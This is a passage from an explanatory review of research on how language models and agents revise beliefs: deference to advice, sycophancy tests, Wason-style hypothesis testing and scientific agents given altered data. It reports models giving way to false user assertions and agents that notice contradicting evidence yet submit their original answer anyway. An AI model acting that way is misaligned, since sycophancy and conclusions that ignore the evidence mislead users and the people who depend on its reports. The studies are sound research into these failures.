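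Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations. One was that Gemma was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. To check this, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed Gemma the wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was not just copying, although it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Another explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. But the bias persisted when the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, which put all the relevant facts in the text.

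In the third test, the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared: the final answer differed from the first in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. This distinguishes the effect from anchoring, in which even a number from a slot machine can influence a judgment. The comparison is imperfect because the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown.

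More recent models also favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. Six open models were up to 26% more confident when the answer was presented as their own. For GPT-5.2, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Stated confidence may partly reflect commitment to an answer rather than the chance that it is right, as Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

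### An objection moves it too far

Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the model is right, the adviser must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.3. If the model is wrong, the adviser must be right, with a probability of 0.7. Bayes' rule then gives

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56

The model should become much less sure but keep its answer. More generally, it should switch only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily when its first answer was hidden:

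| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the clearest case, the adviser was right half the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin flip. Its disagreement still usually changed Gemma's answer when the model was less than 77% confident. Random variation could produce some switching, but not in more than half of the cases.

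The calculation assumes the two models make mistakes independently, but according to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data. If they shared mistakes, the overreaction would be larger than calculated. For example, if both were right in 65% of cases, rather than the 52.5% that independence implies, the ideal confidence after disagreement would be 0.67 instead of 0.56.

On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after disagreement, but only 1.10 times as far after agreement. The comparison with Bayes' rule matters because even an ideal reasoner loses more confidence after disagreement than it gains after agreement. In the example, agreement would raise confidence from 0.75 to 0.875, a gain of 0.125, while disagreement would lower it by 0.19.

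### Both errors in one model

The next table shows how the other models compared. A positive number means the model was more confident in its first answer than Bayes' rule implies, and a negative number means it was less confident.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer after disagreement | Changed a visible answer after disagreement | Silent adviser, visible answer | Disagreement, hidden answer | Disagreement, visible answer |
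|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available | not available |

The last column is misleading by itself. Gemma 3 27B's result there is almost ideal only because its tendency to keep its own answer cancelled out its overreaction to the objection. It was overconfident when nobody objected. GPT-4o gave in to most objections even when it could see its own answer, though about half of its underconfidence when the answer was hidden was already present when the adviser was silent. A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so it wasn't following the advice in any useful sense.

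An agent usually has its earlier conclusions in its context, so the "visible" conditions are closer to its situation. These results suggest that an agent could stick with a poor diagnosis until something challenges it, but also abandon a good one at the first challenge. However, the models tested are old, and they were answering quiz questions rather than carrying out a task.

People tend to make a different mistake, giving too little weight to advice that contradicts them. In the first experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, participants moved their estimates only 24% of the way towards an adviser's, although going halfway is often best. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* describes a memory task in which disagreement from a partner lowered people's confidence by less than agreement raised it. People can also be wary of advice from machines. In *AI-augmented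 decision-making in face matching*, participants who had first judged for themselves were more confident when they rejected wrong AI advice than when they made a mistake, but they were no more confident than that when they switched to follow correct advice. The tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects with the models', but the models showed the opposite asymmetry, responding more to disagreement than to agreement.

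Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models showed no confirmation bias, because they did not give too much weight to advice that agreed with their answers. The evidence supports this well only when the model could not see its earlier answer. When it could see the answer, its confidence was mostly above 0.9 before accounting for the advice, which left little room for agreement to raise it.

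### Judging the option already chosen

Choice-supportive bias can also affect how a model describes the options. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had one agent choose between two candidates. Each candidate had three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics, assigned at random. A second agent learned of the decision and explained what the neutral characteristics meant. GPT-4o then scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

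Across 19 models, most explanations of the chosen candidate's neutral traits were favourable or close to neutral, while every model's average for the rejected candidate was negative. This resembles scenario fulfillment more closely than a change in confidence does, because the model interprets an ambiguous fact in a way that suits a decision. However, a model told about a decision may treat the request as one to justify that decision. GPT-4o, the language model that scored the explanations, might also share the bias.

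When the wording changed from "was chosen" to "was chosen by you", the chosen candidate's average rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3. Zhuang and colleagues report a standard error of 2.09 for the 2.30 average, which is larger than the 1.20 rise. If 2.09 is correctly labeled as a standard error, the rise could be chance.

On the same task, 284 people, most of them with a university degree, averaged 2.11 for their chosen candidate and −2.17 for the other. This gap was wider than many of the models showed. On this test, those models met Arkin's standard of doing better than people.

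### Is it only deference to the user?

Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. A model that drops a correct answer may therefore be showing a tendency to agree with the user, usually called sycophancy, rather than misjudging the evidence. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers even though the question offers no evidence, and asserting something false changed 15–34%.

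Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains their results. They argue that a sycophantic model would overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and would not become more likely to keep its answer when shown that answer. The advice also came from another model rather than from the user, although the user passed it on.

Experimenters can separate deference from a response to evidence by removing the evidence or changing the source. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) removes the evidence. It uses questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and filters out prompts that contain new evidence. Any remaining shift towards the user's opinion should then be deference.

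Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, varied the source of the advice. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The user had more influence than the acquaintance, but the expert, textbook and tool had much more than the user. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the more credible source more often than the user.

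The researchers also varied who the models were told would see the answer, either the user or only a private grader. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models had understood the instruction. So the models weren't simply telling the user one thing and the grader another. Training on human approval could still have created the effect, since a habit learned that way may persist when the user won't see the answer.

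How much models defer to a person depends on how that person is described. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports cases in which a person and another model gave conflicting advice. When the person was described as a friend, models that changed their answer sided with the other model more often than with the person. Describing the person as an expert instead multiplied the odds that they would side with the person by about 14.

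A low rate of deference can also be a sign of stubbornness. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, and also harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in two small open models by setting to zero 1,000 weights that they chose only because those weights supported giving way to users. The models then also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, textbooks and tools.

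However, a model that resists false assertions well may still accept few corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) describes 32,270 challenges to models' answers about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted false assertions least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions almost as well and accepted considerably more corrections, a difference that a single count of changed answers would have hidden.

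### Why advice differs from an instrument reading

In the web shop example, a colleague might tell the agent that the database isn't at fault. The agent can accept or reject that conclusion but can hardly misread it. If the agent instead sees a normal load in the log, it has to work out that this counts against its hypothesis, and it may decide that the log covers a quiet period. Scenario fulfillment happens when the agent interprets evidence like this, and the advice experiments don't test that step. A model that gives way to 85% of objections might still explain away a normal load in the log.

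The colleague may also know something the agent doesn't, so it can be reasonable for the agent to defer even when the colleague gives no reason. On the *Vincennes*, the officer gave Rogers advice when he told him that the plane was possibly a commercial aircraft, whereas the altitude on the screens was an instrument reading.

The tests with tools don't fill this gap, because their tools return answers. The lookup tool used by Shapira and colleagues gave the letter of an option, and most models reacted nearly as strongly when the user merely reported that a tool had returned it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave open models a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem, either as a user's statement or as a tool's output. They describe the result as

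log final odds = w × log initial odds + effect of the evidence

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's statement and from 0 to 0.44 for a tool's output. The models therefore gave their own initial view too little weight, especially against a tool. With w at 0.5 and the 70% adviser from the earlier example, confidence would fall from 0.75 to about 0.43 rather than 0.56, and the model would switch. These models had not yet stated an answer, so the test is comparable to Kumaran and colleagues' hidden condition.

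Expectations also affected which false outputs models accepted. In 65% of cases, Gemma-4-31B accepted the wrong answer it was most inclined to give, but it accepted similar wrong answers in only 6%. This is partly reasonable, since a result that seemed likely beforehand deserves more belief, but it means a faulty instrument is most dangerous when its errors match what the model expects. Being able to spot an error offered little protection. In logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted 93–100% of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

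It is less clear whether models trust a claim more because it appears in a tool result. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The model adopted a false code in 7 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result and in none of 24 when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. But when Bronder announced the records in advance in the prompt, the false code misled the model in all 60 trials with plain text and in 57 with a tool result. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time.

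## Experiments in which agents choose their own tests

In the advice experiments, the researchers decided what the model would learn next. An agent usually decides this itself when it chooses which log to open or which measurement to make. If it runs only tests that its guess is sure to pass, it may never see the evidence that would correct that guess. Psychologists have used a number puzzle to study this side of confirmation bias since 1960, and researchers have since given versions of the puzzle to language models.

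### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was that the three numbers increase. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and the experimenter said whether each triple fitted. Students were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

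One 19-year-old student's session went like this:

| Triples she tried | Her reasons | Answers | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Two added each time, or even numbers in order | All fit | Start with any number and add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | The middle number is the average of the others | Both fit | The middle number is the average of the others (wrong) |
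| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Seven added each time, then three | Both fit | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12 8 4 | The same number subtracted each time | Doesn't fit | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Fits | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

Her first four triples could not have exposed her mistake, because numbers that go up by two also go up, and every such triple would have got a "yes". A single test of 2 4 7 would have exposed it, because that triple fits the true rule but doesn't go up by two. She eventually found the rule largely because the experimenter kept rejecting the wrong ones she announced, whereas an agent looking for the fault in a web shop has nobody to reject its wrong answers.

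Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Wason compared each reason a student gave with the triple it accompanied and all later triples, then divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triple that conflicted with any of their reasons. The 22 also became confident sooner, announcing a rule after fewer than four triples on average, compared with eight for the successful six.

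Students didn't always abandon a wrong rule after the experimenter rejected it. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple they proposed still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that these students were following a strategy that often works. They call it positive testing, which means examining cases where the guess predicts a "yes". Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth. Wason's students usually had a guess that was too narrow, so their positive tests always got a "yes". If the true rule is instead "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is "goes up by two", the guess is too broad, and the positive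 test 1 3 5 refutes it. Tests outside the guess would never reveal this error, because consecutive even numbers always go up by two.

People rarely know which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are the better bet under two common conditions: the thing to be explained is fairly rare, and the guess covers about as many cases as the truth does. If p is the share of cases that have the property, and the guess covers the same share, then

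chance that a positive test refutes the guess = (1 − p)/p × chance that a negative test refutes it

Suppose that 100 of the web shop's 1,000 payments fail, and the agent guesses that payments fail when, and only when, customers use one type of card. Customers used that card for 100 payments, and 60 of those failed. If the agent checks a random payment made with the card, it has a 40% chance of finding one that went through, which would refute the guess. Of the other 900 payments, 40 failed, so a random check there has only a 4.4% chance of refuting it, which makes the positive test nine times as likely to expose the error.

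Wason's rule met the first condition, since only about one triple in six increases, but failed the second, because far fewer triples go up by exactly two. Wason had chosen the rule so that positive tests would mislead. For Klayman and Ha, a good tester looks for the test most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not the example tested fits the guess. So counting how often an agent tests examples that don't fit its guess measures a habit, which may or may not be a fault depending on the problem.

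### Language models on the number puzzle

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned Wason's task into 80 games using 16 rules. Each game begins with a triple that fits at least four of the rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 turns, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the rule.

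The researchers counted a test as compatible if the triple fitted the guess the model had just stated, and as incompatible otherwise. To check the fit, they had another language model translate each guess into a short program and ran the triple through it. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of incompatible and compatible tests, and a ratio of 0.25 means one test in five was incompatible. The researchers stopped counting tests once the model had stated the right rule.

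Their "eleven" models are eight models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. With a prompt based on Wason's instructions, the results were:

| Model | Found the rule | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
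| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its own guess. GPT-4o gained nothing from testing. It found the rule in nine games, each time with a first guess made before any test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was right in only seven games, but it had found the rule in 58 by the end, so it could use test results to revise its guesses.

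Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with more success, which Jhaveri and colleagues take as a sign that confirmation bias holds models back. But the three Qwen3 models each found more rules with reasoning switched on, even though their ratios fell by more than half. An agent can therefore get better at finding rules while testing its guesses less in Wason's sense. Reasoning may have helped the models infer more from the same answers or think of better guesses.

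Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of these games. Jhaveri and colleagues say that their hidden rules are generally broad, but the 16 include "all prime numbers", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". A model that sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "decreasing numbers" might test 9, 6, 3. That test fits the guess, but if the hidden rule is "all prime numbers", the result refutes it. All six models that reasoned did best on rules about properties of numbers, which include these three. This is consistent with positive tests working well against narrow rules, though a model may also just think of primes early.

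A smaller experiment suggests that the ratios were also low because the models had not thought of rival rules to test their guesses against. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. The ratio rose from below 0.2 to between 0.55 and 1.00, so the models seem to have tested more widely once they were shown the rivals. But some of the rise may be due to the length of these games, which allowed only four tests. In the full game, a model stuck on one guess could add dozens of compatible tests and lower the ratio.

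### Did the models do better than Wason's students?

According to Jhaveri and colleagues, 21 of Wason's 29 students (72%) eventually found the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73% looks like a tie, but the two tasks differed in ways that favour each side:

- The students learned when an announcement was wrong. The models heard nothing about their guesses.
- The students had to feel sure before announcing. A model stated a guess on every turn and succeeded if any of them was right, even if it dropped the right rule on the next turn.
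- The students faced one broad rule, chosen to mislead them, while the models faced 16 rules of varying breadth.

The ratios are also hard to compare. GPT-4o's 0.25 is almost the same as the 0.24 for students whose first announced rule was wrong, but Wason checked each reason against all later triples and averaged by person. Jhaveri and colleagues checked each triple against only the latest guess and pooled all the games. We therefore can't tell from these results whether models meet Arkin's standard of doing better than people. But the results do rule out the stronger idea that a machine will look for evidence against its own guess just because it has no pride.

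### Finding out what causes what

Agents that look for faults usually need to find a cause, not a pattern in numbers. To study how children find causes, developmental psychologists use a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Jhaveri and colleagues used a text version of this test from *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), by GX-Chen and colleagues. There are four or eight objects, and two or three of them are blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine needs all the blickets, at least one, or exactly one. The model again has 45 turns to guess and test, and it must name both the blickets and the rule.

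Suppose the machine is on with objects 0 and 1, and the model guesses that it needs both. If the guess is right, adding object 2 should leave the machine on, but so it would if object 0 worked alone. Removing object 1 is a better test because the machine should switch off if it needs both objects and stay on if object 0 is enough. Jhaveri and colleagues would count this as an incompatible test. They would also count placing object 3 on the machine by itself, which the model might do while confident that nothing would happen. Their ratio therefore can't be used to separate risky incompatible tests from safe ones.

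Success across 192 games ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 80% for QwQ-32B, and models with higher ratios again did better. Reasoning had a less consistent effect than in the number puzzle. It raised success from 11% to 32% in Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 50% in Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 64% to 57% in Qwen3-32B, where the ratio also fell from 1.00 to 0.54. The causal test therefore gives more reason than the number puzzle to think that narrow testing does harm, although a seven-point drop in one model is weak evidence.

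### Agents doing laboratory work

Puzzles isolate the choice of test, but the answer is always "yes" or "no", which leaves little to misread. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents that also had to interpret their results. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it had to identify the metal ions in a limited amount of solution by adding reagents, holding samples in a flame and watching for colours.

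The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, each with two simple scaffolds. To examine how the agents reasoned, the researchers took 626 traces, the written records of single runs, and analysed them in three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages. It labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about the evidence or commitments to an answer. Every tool result counted as evidence.
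2. In a second pass, the same model drew links between the steps, for instance from a test to its result, from a result to a judgment that used it, or from an old hypothesis to its updated version.
3. The researchers searched the linked steps for set patterns. A result that led to no later judgment or hypothesis counted as ignored evidence. A hypothesis that gave way to a new one because of the evidence counted as revision after refutation.

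Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a hypothesis after refutation in 26%. In 53% of traces, they stated a hypothesis that they never tested. They used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read contrary evidence correctly but kept its original belief. It was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra and had settled on an isopropyl ester. When it simulated that compound's spectrum, one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, whereas the real sample showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then decided that simulations can contain errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. This resembles the Patriot officers who kept a first impression when they could explain away the latest evidence.

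### What the 68% and the 26% count

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reported that the agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent met no refutation, for example because its first hypothesis was right. The figure therefore doesn't show that the agents disregarded about three refutations in four.

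The figures for each model give a rough idea of what happened when agents did meet contrary evidence:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

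Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in nearly twice as many traces as those in which it left a contradiction unresolved. GPT-4o did each in about the same number of traces. A trace can contain both, and it counts only once however many refutations it contains, so we can't calculate from these figures what share of refutations the agents heeded. That share was probably well above 26%, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was well short of what a careful scientist would want, since that model left a contradiction unresolved in almost a quarter of its traces.

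The 68% figure also needs care because, as Science News correctly explains, it counts a trace if the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that runs 30 tests therefore has more chances to be counted than one that runs five. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best on the tasks and called the most tools, has the worst rate. Ignoring a result can also be harmless. The rate was 82% on tasks with a known procedure, where a result may be just a list of files, and 60% on tasks that required hypotheses. But some cases were serious. In one, the agent requested a list of 20 molecules that matched its formula, then guessed structures one by one without using the list, which contained the right answer.

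The labelling method probably inflated the count as well. The researchers counted evidence as ignored when a link was missing, and they had told the labelling model to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a result without mentioning it, or only many messages later, the model could easily have missed the connection. Three experts who checked 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but their task was mostly to confirm existing labels, which is easier than noticing missing ones.

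One published example suggests that researchers who label an agent's beliefs from its words can miss a change in what it does. GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation. The researchers present this as a belief the agent never revised, because it didn't retract the claim in any later message. But several attempts later the agent was using a file inside that folder, so it had corrected the mistake without announcing it.

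Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces along with those of the other two models. This is a lesser concern because it found more ignored evidence in its own traces than in theirs, which would be unlikely if it had favoured itself.

Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that human scientists revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed, and that this is "not the case with AI". The study included no people, so it can't support the comparison. Wason's students also failed to revise their ideas as needed, although they were psychology undergraduates solving a puzzle, not chemists in a laboratory.

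Another part of the study gives some evidence against lock-in. The researchers started some runs partway through, with the opening steps of an earlier run already in the agent's context. On tasks with a known procedure, agents that inherited steps from a failed run succeeded about as often as agents that started afresh. On tasks that required hypotheses, success rose only when agents inherited nearly all of a successful run.

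Newer models have replaced all three of those tested. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better models succeed more often without reasoning differently, but in their data Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after refutation in about three times as many traces as gpt-oss-120b. This is some reason to expect later models to revise more often. The study stopped each run after 20 to 40 calls to the model, so it does not show how agents treat evidence over much longer tasks.

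### Agents that started with a false rule

In most of these experiments, the agent came up with the wrong guess itself. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 100 children aged 7 to 10 who were given a wrong guess. An adult told them that each key opens the box of the same colour, which is true only of the red box. The children then had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The number on the key actually has to match the number of shapes on the box. Although 66% of the children opened all five boxes, only 15% could then apply the true rule to new ones.

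The keys did not always work, even in the right box, so a failure did not rule a key out. Suppose a child is 60% sure of a key, and the right key opens its box 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is right falls to about 31% after one failure and about 12% after a second. Trying the same key again is therefore reasonable for a while, though an observer might mistake it for stubbornness.

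Qin and colleagues then had language models attempt a simulated version, also starting from the colour rule. The models wrote each hypothesis as a small program that predicts which key opens which box. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, with ten hypotheses at a time, consistently opened all the boxes in fewer than 70 attempts. GPT-5.2 did so with a single hypothesis. To open all the boxes, the models had to depart from the colour rule, which opens only one.

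However, the models relied on separate software to choose the most informative key to try next, score how well each hypothesis fitted the results, and prompt them to rewrite the worst one. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can replace a failing rule when it is prompted to, but not that an agent would notice the failure on its own. The children's results also show that it is possible to open the boxes without understanding how they work.

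### Beliefs that evidence did not overturn

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) left more of the judgment to the agent but made it keep records. Their agent, built on GPT-5.5, investigated which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for three families of materials, and why. It had to register every hypothesis with a probability, and it could change that probability only by attaching evidence that passed a check. It could declare a hypothesis supported if its probability was 0.8 or above, and refuted if it was 0.2 or below.

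The agent registered between 10 and 20 hypotheses for each family, and evidence moved some of them across 0.5 in both directions. One explanation, based on how electrons distort the crystal, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent then modified it, and the new version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83. These changes show that the agent did not simply defend its first ideas.

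But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 stayed at or above 0.5, and the agent declared them all supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason to be, or it may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough to overturn them.

The origin of the confident hypotheses favours the first explanation. New hypotheses started with an average confidence of 0.35, while those the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81. Many of the high starting values therefore rested on evidence the agent had already collected.

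However, a perfect record of confirmed hypotheses is suspicious. If 15 independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 15 are true is only about 4%. An agent should also be more cautious when it merges several claims into one rule, because the rule is wrong if any of the claims is wrong. If four independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

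The agent decided how much each piece of evidence counted, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right. A researcher could find out by giving the agent a confident but false hypothesis and data that contradict it, then checking whether the agent lowers the hypothesis's probability.

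## Experiments that change the evidence an agent receives

Investigators could show that the *Vincennes* crew's altitude reports were wrong only because the Aegis tapes had recorded what the radar measured. An experimenter who edits the data before an agent sees them knows from the start what the data show. They can run the same agent on the original data and on data altered to support another answer, then check whether its conclusion changes. Of the laboratory methods, this most closely resembles a crew misreading its screens. It also avoids a weakness of the trace study of scientific agents, in which another model had to judge from an agent's words whether it had used a result.

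### One question, three versions of the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this design to multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. From an existing benchmark of 193 questions, they kept 18 for which a simple statistic, chosen in advance and computed from the supplied file, identifies the official answer.

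One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The official answer is PECAM1. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 scores highest. Zhang and Li then edited the file and ran their agents on each version, 16 times in all:

| Version | Edit | Gene the data support | Answers |
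|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 runs |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16 runs, though in three the agent reported that the data did not support an answer |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 | PECAM1 in 11 runs, PAX7 in 5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the deletion. It wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. The agent read the file correctly, so its error differs from that of the coordinator who called out a descent. It more closely resembles an officer seeing the plane climb and still reporting an F-14.

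To check that changed answers weren't due to random variation, Zhang and Li also made a version with the cells and genes in a different order and new labels for the samples. The Claude agents gave the same answer as before in 98% of cases, the same rate as when they ran twice on the same file. Zhang and Li also rewrote every file in one standard format because, during development, an agent had discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file.

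### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that analysed the file from one that remembered the answer. Zhang and Li therefore define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs that meet three conditions:

1. With intact data, the agent gives the official answer.
2. With the key evidence withdrawn, it changes its answer or states that the data don't support one.
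3. With the evidence reversed, it gives the answer that the data now support.

On the PECAM1 question, accuracy was 100%, but only three of the 16 runs met all three conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 19%.

Across the 18 questions, agents running on three Claude models were 95% accurate. They were 83% accurate with no data at all, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. Two GPT models gave similar results:

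| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Some of its lead came from switching answers after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. If the second condition requires an explicit statement that evidence is missing, all the agents fall to between 17% and 28%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were few questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

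The withdrawal condition is a poor measure of scenario fulfillment because the agents had to choose one of the listed options. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent could still work out that the other three genes mark other kinds of cell, which made PECAM1 a sensible guess. In 35% of withdrawal runs, the Claude agents stated that the data couldn't decide the question, and in 84% of those they gave the official answer anyway. Many abstained when Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data. The reversed files are a better test because they support a definite answer, and guessing by elimination doesn't lead back to the old one.

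### Prior knowledge or poor analysis?

An agent might keep PECAM1 because it analysed the reversed file badly, or because it already knew that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells. Zhang and Li separated these explanations by replacing every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the files and the questions. The evidence stayed the same, but an agent could no longer recognise the genes. On the ten questions suited to this test, the results for the Claude agents were:

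| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently do the analysis, because they were nearly as accurate without the names, and they followed reversed evidence in almost every run. Their prior knowledge had been interfering with it. Hiding the names also removes other hints, so Zhang and Li treat prior knowledge as an important explanation but not necessarily the only one.

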